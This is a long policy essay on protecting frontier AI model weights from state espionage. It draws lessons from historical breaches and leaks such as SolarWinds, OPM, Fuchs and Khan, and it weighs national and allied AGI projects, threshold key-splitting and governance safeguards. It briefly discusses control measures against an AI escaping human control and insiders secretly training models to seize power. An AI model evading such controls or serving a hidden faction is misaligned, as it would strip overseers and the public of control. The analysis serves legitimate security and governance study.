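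Most of the harm fell on people outside OPM. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes the House Republicans' report, which judged that the damage to the intelligence agencies "will never be truly known". The same externality makes AI companies spend too little on security, and it can also affect a public agency that has to pay for security out of its own budget while others bear the loss.

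In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service reached nine federal agencies through a company that sold them software. Auditors working for Congress reconstructed the operation in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022):

1. The Russians broke into SolarWinds, a Texan maker of network management software, as early as January 2019.
2. In February 2020 they began hiding malicious code in a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates.
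3. Customers could download the bad updates from late March. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers.
4. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received the code. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers went on to break into fewer than 100 of them.

A private security firm found the first evidence in November, about eight months after the malicious updates became available. Anne Neuberger, the White House official leading the response, said the attackers had probably obtained any email or file on the networks they entered, according to SecurityWeek.

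Lohn told a congressional advisory commission that most major intrusions have come from basic lapses such as default passwords. The OPM breach fits that description, but the SolarWinds breach fits it less well, because agencies let the attackers in by installing updates promptly, which is normally good practice.

The Chinese intrusions that investigators found in 2024 also went through private firms. A group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon entered at least nine American telecoms companies. It collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by senior political figures, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign service that learns whom the FBI is tapping can work out which of its own agents are in danger. A 1994 law requires carriers to have these systems, so the government's own access gave spies an extra reason to break in.

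### The loss of the CIA's and NSA's hacking tools

The CIA and the NSA both lost control of hacking tools in the same period, though intelligence agencies might be expected to protect secrets better than a personnel office because they know how spies work.

In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from the network where the agency built its tools. The estimate is so wide because the network kept no adequate record of what its users did. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the material.

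The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes basic failures in the agency's own security. Users shared administrators' passwords. The agency had no effective controls to stop them from copying data to removable drives, and it had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments. Yet the network had passed its official certification and met every CIA requirement of the time. The investigators blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of protecting them. Critics usually make the same complaint about AI companies in a race. These findings became public only because prosecutors used the report as evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained excerpts, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

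A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published samples of the NSA's hacking tools online in August 2016 and released its last large collection in April 2017. Other attackers quickly used the tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which used some of the tools, caused billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the material.

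At least one other group already had some of the tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces a version of an NSA tool to an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Buckeye is a hacking group that others link to China, though Symantec, a security company, does not name countries. Eric Chien, a Symantec director, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for so long without anyone noticing.

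Symantec thinks Buckeye may have captured the traffic from an NSA attack and built its own version of the NSA's tools from what it found. It considered this more likely than theft from a badly protected NSA server or a leak by an insider. If Symantec is right, the NSA exposed its tools by using them. AI companies face a similar problem when a rival trains an imitation on their models' answers.

### Bombs, centrifuges and fighters

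The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a joint effort by the United States, Britain and Canada. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret Communist, joined it with the British mission. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reports that Britain certified that he could be trusted and the Americans asked no further questions because Britain was a sovereign ally. Britain had known since 1941 that German police reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but had no way to check them.

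Fuchs passed on what he learned while working on uranium enrichment in New York and then on the bomb at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. MI5, the British security service, acknowledges in *Klaus Fuchs* that it investigated him after the war and found nothing incriminating. He kept spying until 1949, when decoded Soviet messages exposed him. Even then, MI5 read his letters and listened to his calls without finding evidence, and had to persuade him to confess.

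Estimates of how much time the spying saved the Soviet Union mostly agree. The Joint Committee thought that Fuchs and three others had saved it at least 18 months. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs alone had saved it one to two years, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said one or two years at most in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had reason to play down the spies' help and American officials had reason to play it up, so their agreement makes the figure more believable. A New York Times journalist guessed that the spying could have saved as much as ten years.

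Leaving out the British would also have harmed the project. American scientists told the committee almost unanimously that they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues.

URENCO, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium, had stricter rules on paper. Its founding treaty barred citizens of other countries from seeing confidential information unless a joint committee of the three governments agreed. Each government enforced the rules in its own country.

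A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited an enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he spent 16 days translating designs for advanced German centrifuges, unsupervised. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, reports that he also took documents home to translate and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the details of nearly 100 suppliers.

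Nobody had asked the joint committee to approve him. A British minister told Parliament that the Dutch reported neither his departure nor the apparent breach until long afterwards (Hansard, 1979). Tam Dalyell, the member who raised the case, argued that an early warning might have led Britain to stop Pakistan from buying inverters, the devices that control centrifuge motors. Pakistan began buying them in Europe in August 1975, and British export controls on them took effect in November 1978.

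Khan's motives may have changed after he got the job. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A thorough check in 1972 might have found nothing wrong. Even with checks every 13 months, the shortest interval in the SL5 draft, none might have fallen in the four months between the test and the letter. Close supervision had a better chance of catching him. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence became suspicious of his questions soon after he started, although the British file indicates no concerns before 1975.

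The stolen designs were very valuable to Pakistan, which first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan later sold centrifuge technology abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that, according to Dutch officials, it had apparently reached Libya and North Korea. The Netherlands and its partners could not control where the stolen designs went next.

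Data on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with eight partner countries, leaked partly through contractors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that hackers, apparently Chinese, had entered contractors' networks and copied several terabytes of data on the jet's design and electronics. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, disputed the report. In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from a small Australian subcontractor that still used default passwords. Australia said none of it was classified. Many analysts think stolen data helped China design its own stealth fighters, but nobody outside China knows how much time it saved.

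### Undiscovered thefts and well-kept secrets

The known cases don't show how often governments or companies succeed in keeping secrets from other states. A foreign service that steals a secret usually keeps quiet, and a government that successfully protects one has little reason to discuss it. The CIA's investigators conceded that if a state had taken the hacking tools and not published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the agency could also miss the theft of the vast majority of data on similar CIA systems.

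Evidence of spying can take decades to become public, as it did at Los Alamos. Until 1995 the public knew of two Soviet spies there, Fuchs and David Greenglass, a US Army machinist. That year the US government released decoded Soviet messages that identified a third, the American physicist Theodore Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, named a fourth, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had arrived in 1944. The FBI had learned of Seborer's role from an informant in 1955, but the evidence was in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands.

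These discoveries weaken a common conclusion from the Fuchs case, that the danger came from partners. In 1951 the Joint Committee named four people who had betrayed atomic secrets or probably had, three of them British scientists. It also said that, as far as anyone knew, American defences had not been breached since mid-1946. Of the four spies now known to have worked at Los Alamos, only Fuchs came through an ally, and the United States had recruited the other three itself.

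Governments seem to have kept some other secrets. The US Air Force first flew the F-117, an attack aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar, in 1981 and did not show it to the public until November 1988. It kept the aircraft at a remote base in Nevada and flew them only at night. The secret was never complete, since officials had announced in 1980 that they were working on stealth technology. Rumours of a stealth fighter were common enough for a toy company to sell a model of one, but the model looked nothing like the real aircraft. No public evidence shows that the Soviet Union got the design in those years, though it may have done so undetected.

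The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most Americans and, to a large extent, from Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it. Supporters of large secret projects sometimes cite it as a success. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a single international AI laboratory, argues that secrets can stay secret with enough motivation and resources. It gives the example of the US military hiding the nature of the bomb project from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But a laboratory meant to keep AI models from a top intelligence service should be judged by whether that service gets in, and the Manhattan Project failed that test.

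The codebreaking project that exposed Fuchs is a similar case. The United States kept it so secret that prosecutors could not use the messages in court, and the public did not learn of it for decades. But the Soviet Union had learned of it by the end of the 1940s from William Weisband, a linguist who worked with the American codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence.

### How model weights differ from earlier secrets

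When Fuchs had no copy of a document to smuggle out, he wrote down the equations and data from memory, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so a thief has to copy an AI model's weights as a file. This makes the weights easier to protect than a bomb design, but an AI company's training methods can leak through people's memories, much as Fuchs's equations did.

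Large files are harder to steal, but their size offers only limited protection. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fills one terabyte. The CIA's thief took at least 180 gigabytes and possibly 34 terabytes. A limit on network traffic does not stop someone who can carry out a drive. Still, the investigators thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks had not obtained the folder holding the finished versions of all the tools. That folder was several terabytes, which made it harder to export, and the CIA had protected it better than the rest.

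In another respect, weights are harder to protect than bomb designs, because a thief doesn't need to understand what they copy. Soviet intelligence needed a spy who understood physics. When a Soviet official asked Greenglass for a formula describing the bomb's explosive lenses, he couldn't supply it, and his sketches were worth much less than Fuchs's data. The Manhattan Project employed about 200,000 people across the three countries, but this need for expertise meant that only a few hundred had both the training and the access to do great damage. A technician who can reach an AI company's storage system could take a working model without knowing how it was trained.

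Stolen weights are also closer to a finished product than stolen nuclear designs were. As Flerov pointed out, the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and produce plutonium. Pakistan had to find suppliers and build a plant. A state that steals weights needs suitable chips and some engineering skill, but it may already have both. Lohn argues that blueprints for chipmaking machines, by contrast, are of little use without engineers who have decades of experience. He warns that companies are now writing down more of these engineers' practical knowledge so that AI systems can use it, which gives a thief more to steal.

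A secret is harder to keep when it is in constant use. A government can lock a bomb design in a safe, and the Air Force could keep its F-117s in their hangars until dark. But a company's best AI model may run on thousands of chips all day while staff repair the machines and customers send it questions. Each of these activities gives an attacker an opportunity that a stored file does not.

The main advantage for AI companies is that their secrets need protecting for less time. Lohn said in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. If so, stealing a model saves the thief months, provided the thief can keep up with later progress. A defence that held for a year could therefore be very valuable, whereas URENCO's centrifuge designs were still worth stealing, selling and copying decades after Khan took them.

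### Did classified and isolated systems do better?

The SolarWinds hack is the best comparison because the same attackers targeted many networks at once. The Department of Justice found that they might have reached about 3 per cent of its mailboxes, but saw no sign that they had entered classified systems. Treasury staff described a serious breach that had begun in July 2020 and said they did not know its full depth, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack*. Satter reported for Reuters that the treasury secretary said the attackers had entered the department's unclassified network, but that it had seen no break-in on the classified one.

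Isolation may not be the only reason the classified systems escaped, since Fortune (2020) reported that the Pentagon had detected no intrusions from the campaign on any of its networks, including the unclassified ones. The government also made these statements within weeks of the campaign's discovery, after missing the attackers for months. But it makes sense that the classified systems escaped, because the malicious code had to contact its controllers over the internet and could not do so from a network without a connection.

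The F-35 reports support the same conclusion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers did not get the most sensitive data on the aircraft, which was kept on computers with no internet connection.

Isolating a network has also failed to stop outside attackers, who can get malware carried into it without connecting to it themselves. In 2008 an infected USB drive carried a foreign intelligence service's malware onto the US military's classified networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later. Stuxnet reached isolated computers in Iran in a similar way.

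Insiders defeated the protection more often than outsiders did. The CIA's tools were on a network separate from the agency's main one, and the spies at Los Alamos worked behind guarded gates. The Joint Committee observed that nobody had stolen atomic secrets by breaking in, and concluded that trustworthy staff mattered more than barriers or control of documents. It based that conclusion on cases involving 1940s technology, but the CIA's loss 70 years later fits it.

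Contractors and suppliers provided a way in even more often than disloyal staff, including at URENCO and OPM, in the SolarWinds campaign and in the F-35 programme. Partner governments contributed by vouching for Fuchs and failing to report Khan, although Los Alamos had enough American spies for its secrets to leak without an ally's help. Governments' ordinary office networks look no safer than those of a well-run company, and OPM's was probably worse. Classified, isolated systems seem to have been better at keeping out remote attackers. A company that built similar systems would still need to watch its staff, including the administrators who can copy the model weights, and control every drive that enters or leaves.

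## Would one government-led national project be easier to defend?

Governments seem to keep remote attackers out best when they isolate a system and run it themselves. Some people therefore want the United States to merge the leading companies' frontier AI work into one government-led project inside such a system. The project's goal is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them.

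### What the proposals would centralise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security in an internal memo, did much to popularise the idea. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, work in a SCIF, and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centres.

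Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that this is almost enough on its own to justify the project. But a company can get government help with vetting, intelligence and buildings without merging with its rivals, so this doesn't explain why there should be only one project. Aschenbrenner compares the companies' future relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but such a relationship doesn't guarantee security, since data on the F-35 leaked partly through contractors.

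In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted Congress to fund the programme and the Pentagon to play a part in it. It stressed partnership with industry but gave no specific plan for the investment. The main aim was to reach AGI before China, and people rushing to do that could easily neglect security, as the CIA's toolmakers did.

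The most detailed study of how to run and protect such a project is *America’s Superintelligence Project* by Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, spies, AI researchers and data-centre builders. They found severe weaknesses in the places where companies now train their models:

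- A former special forces soldier who inspected one data centre judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. The building had cost about $2 billion, and a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.
- One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the world's server management controllers, so tampering at that one company could affect servers almost everywhere.
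- Most electrical substations for data centres contain Chinese parts that an attacker could use for sabotage.
- In a live demonstration, hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from nothing but the power its hardware drew.

Harris and Harris also write that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that insiders told them states were regularly stealing model weights. No such theft has been publicly confirmed. Because the insiders are anonymous, readers can't tell whether they knew of thefts that the companies kept quiet or were repeating suspicions. The findings about buildings and parts are easier to believe, because they rest partly on a site visit and agree with what NIST's researchers found.

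Most specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose that companies do the research while the Energy Department supervises the project, including its security, control of the AI and chain of command. The work would take place at a new site far from any city, and it would have to be in one region because intelligence specialists thought the links between distant campuses would be too exposed. Private investors would keep funding the AI itself in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight. The government could hardly pay for everything, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

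This plan is close to Nevo's state-owned data centres, except that the companies would work there as one team. The new site matters more for security than the merger. If the government merged the companies but left their models in today's data centres, it would inherit all the weaknesses listed above.

### One target or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They begin with the security advantages of merging projects. Attackers would have fewer security systems to break and perhaps fewer models to steal. The merged project would have more money for defence than any one company. It would also work closely with the government, so it could use the state's best protection.

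They give three reasons why these advantages might not be enough. First, a single national project would be a more tempting target, so foreign states would attack it harder and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. Second, the project might be very large. Some weaknesses multiply with the number of companies, because each has its own login system and security staff, but others grow with the number of employees and buildings. A project bigger than all the companies it replaced combined could have more ways in than those companies had in total. Third, the government could instead protect several companies by supplying good security or requiring it, and research could make that security cheaper for all of them.

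Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but attackers would want them more, and they can't say which effect would be larger. That may depend on the attacker. Better defences would stop many criminal groups and weaker states, however much they wanted the model. China has more skill and a stronger motive, and might put in more effort. Centralising is therefore more likely to keep a dangerous model from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

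Critics reply that several projects are only as safe as the weakest of them, because a spy service needs to steal only one good model. With several projects, more people also know each important idea and can leak it. Hadshar and Davidson would answer that the government can bring every company up to the same standard. They see no reason in principle why it could not, but add that they are not security experts. One practical reason for doubt is that the government already has too few people for its red teams, and covering four companies would spread them more thinly than covering one project.

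Another criticism is that the projects should be compared at the same level of capability rather than on the same date, because attackers' interest depends mostly on how good a model is. If a merged project pooled everyone's chips and reached a dangerous capability level a year sooner, its defenders would have a year less to prepare. A merger could also slow research through bureaucracy, which would give defenders more time.

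### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have equally good models and each runs a 20 per cent risk of theft over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance that no model is stolen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, which leaves a 49 per cent chance that at least one is. A single, better-defended project with a 25 per cent risk looks much safer. But if concentrating the work in one place attracted more attacks and raised that risk to 50 per cent, the single project would be no safer than the three companies.

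| Invented case | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Three companies, 20 per cent each, independent | 49 per cent |
| Three companies, 20 per cent each, with some shared weaknesses | 37 per cent |
| Three companies, 20 per cent each, which always fall together | 20 per cent |
| Three companies with government help, 9 per cent each, independent | 25 per cent |
| One national project | 25 per cent |
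| One national project that attracts stronger attacks | 50 per cent |

The risks are probably not independent, because the companies buy many of the same chips, use many of the same software libraries and hire some of the same contractors. A former state hacker told Harris and Harris that libraries used by leading AI companies had been compromised several times. The second row is based on a 10 per cent chance that one shared flaw lets attackers into all three companies at once, and separate weaknesses make up the rest of each company's 20 per cent risk. The chance of at least one theft is then lower than if the risks were independent, because the thefts tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where a break-in at one company always means a break-in at all three, the three companies are safer than the national project even before the project attracts any extra attacks.

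Dependence between thefts can also raise the chance of at least one. A spy service with one first-rate team might target only one company. If the thefts never coincided, the chance of at least one would rise to 60 per cent.

The fourth row is the most relevant to the choice between a partnership and a merger. To match the national project's 25 per cent risk, government help would have to cut each company's risk from 20 per cent to about 9. A voluntary scheme seems unlikely to do that, because a company can ignore it. A legal mandate with regular test attacks might, though nobody has measured how much such attacks reduce the risk.

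The sum treats every theft as equally bad, which favours the single project. A thief who got inside a national project could take the combined work of all three companies, instead of just one company's model and methods.

How much a merger would raise the risk depends on how hard foreign states are already trying. If China now runs ordinary state operations against three companies, it could respond to a merger with a top-priority operation against the new project, with up to a hundred times the budget, and the risk could quite possibly rise from 25 to 50 per cent. If the companies already face top-priority operations, a merger would change much less. Harris and Harris lean towards thinking that they do, and doubt that China could push much harder. But they also expect China to speed up its own programme and try to disrupt the American one, and everyone they asked agreed that such a project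 could not hide its use of electricity. This objection to a single project becomes weaker with each new model that is valuable enough to attract the best spies even without a merger.

A single site also gives an attacker one place to disable. Harris and Harris point out that if saboteurs disabled it during a race, the staff would have to stop work or move the models to an ordinary data centre, where they would be easier to steal. The project would therefore need strong protection against physical attack even if theft were the only concern. It would probably also need a second secure site, which would reduce the savings from having only one.

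### Who would control it

Even a project that kept out every spy would leave a small group in charge of the world's most capable AI. This is the main objection to centralising, and it is why Hadshar and Davidson, though very uncertain, come down against it. Rival companies now have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they compete to sell their best models to the public. A single project would have no American rivals and less reason to share what it built. It would also work more closely with the president and the security agencies than separate companies do. Hadshar and Davidson worry that insiders could secretly train the models to serve particular people, which few outsiders would be able to detect, and then use the models to seize power.

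Aschenbrenner considers private chief executives the greater danger. He argues that democracies put their armed forces under elected governments and restrain those governments through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. They don't keep nuclear weapons in check, he points out, by giving several companies their own arsenals. He adds that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed in their first test. He is probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

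Traditional checks on a leader's power work partly because a leader needs many people to carry out an order, and superintelligence could remove that need. Harris and Harris want the country to be ready for a national project, but they warn that one person at a computer might be able to launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's agreement. A political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

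Nuclear weapons are not a very comforting precedent either. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and that polls find most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A national project that copied the American arrangement would move power from a few chief executives to the president alone.

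Supporters and sceptics have both suggested safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson describe a project that would do only pretraining and safety tests, while many private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. The law could bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. Harris and Harris suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions independently, and regularly checking those people for signs of threats or foreign influence. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because some AI companies now filter what officials hear.

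Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. A company in a competitive market shares its models because it would lose customers if it didn't. A national project would share them only because of a policy, and its leaders could drop the policy once they had enough power to ignore objections. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this.

Strict security makes the problem worse. To prevent leaks, the project would have to keep its decisions within a small group, because every legislator or auditor who learned its secrets would be another person a spy could recruit. Sharing the models would also weaken security, since each private company that received the weights would become a target again. The project could make companies work inside its own secure site, or it could give them slightly weaker models, so that a thief who robbed a company wouldn't get the best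 one. The second option seems the better compromise, because the companies would keep some independence from the project's managers.

### Security rules for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules to reduce the risks if the United States centralises AGI, but takes no position on whether it should. Several of the rules concern security.

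| Provision | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Isolated data centres | An air gap would rule out a remote off-switch, so the president would order a halt through a designated person in the project |
| Plan for stolen weights | Officials would prepare for crisis talks with whoever held the copy, since nobody can take it back |
| Plan for an internal coup | The government might shut the project down or send in the military |
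| Board | Civilian technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could block the training or internal use of a model |
| Audit | A special inspector general could examine safety work, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe |
| Emergency pauses | Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, with senior approval for a longer stop |
| Separate intelligence unit | Analysts would track rivals' progress independently of the builders, who might exaggerate it to justify going faster |

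Many of these rules aim mainly to stop an AI system from escaping human control, and some would create openings for spies. A foreign agent with a technical job could use the pause rule to interrupt training. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of this in return for a fast response to danger, and limits the risk by requiring a senior manager to approve any pause of more than an hour. A stricter rule would let staff request a pause but not start one. Board members would have the same access to sites and information as contractors working there, so they would need the same vetting and protection.

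The plan for preventing a coup has a bigger gap. Soldiers could stop plotters inside the project, but they are under the command of the president, who could be one of the plotters. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wider problem of concentrated power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside the paper's scope.

The separate intelligence unit could also help protect the weights by giving managers an honest estimate of the project's lead. Managers who think they are about to lose a race are likely to drop slow security measures first. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that false beliefs about German progress had made them less cautious.

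### State control in 2026

By December 2026 the United States had not merged its AI companies, but state control of them had become a political issue. Early that year the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to accept government contracts. Fortune's AI editor, quoted by SoylentNews, speculated that using the Act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the same law to reserve so many chips for a national project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

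Altman, who runs OpenAI, said around the same time that it might be better if a government project built AGI, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

In October Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that the country cannot leave it to oligarchs. This is a case for public accountability. Nationalisation would do little against spies at first, because the company would keep the same servers, suppliers and staff.

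Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that people demand sweeping political control of every major new technology, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to distrust such demands, but it can't show whether AI is more like the telephone or the atomic bomb.

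A country that tried a single project and regretted it might be unable to go back to several. Leicht argues that a state controlling the chips and the best models could use them to watch for competitors and stay ahead of them, so its control might last. Most earlier technologies gave governments no such advantage.

Aschenbrenner thinks that some form of national project is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. They write that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that at least two can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. Competition law also discourages mergers, and the government can get much of what it wants through defence contracts. Events in 2026 fit their view better so far. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked to review others before release, but left the companies separate.

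Aschenbrenner's dates still run to 2028, however, and he expects a likely trigger to be the discovery that China has penetrated the leading companies. In that case Washington would start building its secure site only after China had been inside those companies, and construction could take well over a year.

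## Could a project shared by allied countries be made secure?

The main objection to a single national project is that one government would control it. If several allied governments ran a project together, each could help stop the others from misusing it. But every extra building, government or employee with access gives spies another way in. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, has described such a project in unusual detail, so his plan is a good one for examining whether a shared project could withstand a top intelligence service.

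### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill sets out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress, does not currently plan to take it further, and expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

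His model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains how it worked. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding another 12.5 per cent. An American company managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. The network covered the world by 1969. A later agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

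Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing control but not for keeping secrets, because its members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for classified use, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn about their technology. An AGI project would have to share control while keeping most of the technology from most of the people involved.

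MacAskill's nine founders are the five English-speaking countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance and four countries essential for making advanced chips. Each would invest in proportion to its share.

| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea | 15 per cent between them |
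| Countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10 per cent, reserved |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23 per cent, sold in stages |

Votes are allocated in proportion to shares, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI or when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

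The reserved shares apparently carry no votes. If so, and if other countries bought fewer than 11 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would hold more than two-thirds of all the votes. Only the requirement for six founders would then stop it from taking even major decisions alone, and MacAskill leaves that requirement out of his draft treaty.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the research, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of six founders.

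These measures mainly protect the partners from the United States, which might otherwise seize the data centres once it had AGI. MacAskill says much less about how to keep out foreign spies, although his draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even through a state's cyberattack. RAND claims less than this even for SL5.

### Splitting the key

To lock the weights, MacAskill suggests secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project could encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key into nine shares, one for each founder. Any six founders could then rebuild the key, but five would learn nothing about it from their shares.

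A smaller case shows how this is possible. Suppose three people share a secret number, 7, so that any two of them can recover it. All the sums use a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2.

1. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and writes down the line y = 7 + 3x.
2. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16, which are 10, 2 and 5 on the clock.
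3. Each of the three people gets one of these points.

Two people can find the secret by working out the line through their points and taking its value at x = 0. One person alone can't find it, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that secret and the person's point, so all 11 remain equally likely.

To require six of the nine holders, the line is replaced by a curve, y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where k is the key and the other five numbers are random. Six points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key, but with only five, every possible key remains equally likely. A faster computer does not help, so the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 could not break this part of the lock. They might affect other parts, such as digital signatures, if those used the vulnerable algorithms.

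Unlocking the stored weights would require shares from six founders, so the five members of the Five Eyes would still need one from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan or South Korea.

A spy service that stole the encrypted file would also need six shares to rebuild the key. To deny the model to everyone, it would only have to destroy four of the nine, because the remaining five could not rebuild the key. Suppose, as an invented example, that each founder has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious breach.

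| What the attacker wants | What it has to breach | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| To read the stored weights | Six key shares | About 1 in 16,000 |
| To lock everyone out of the stored weights | Four key shares | 0.8 per cent |
| To copy the weights from a running model | One data centre, if each founder has one that runs the model | 61 per cent |

An attacker would be much more likely to steal six shares if all nine founders kept theirs in the same kind of device and that device had a flaw. The founders could reduce this risk by buying devices from different manufacturers. But even a perfect lock would leave the much larger risk in the last row.

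### Protecting weights in use

A chip can't normally run a model while the model's weights are encrypted. Once six founders have released their shares of the key, whoever controls the computer that rebuilds it can keep both the key and the weights, and the founders cannot undo their consent. The country that hosts the chips could steal a new model even earlier, by copying it during training before anyone had encrypted it.

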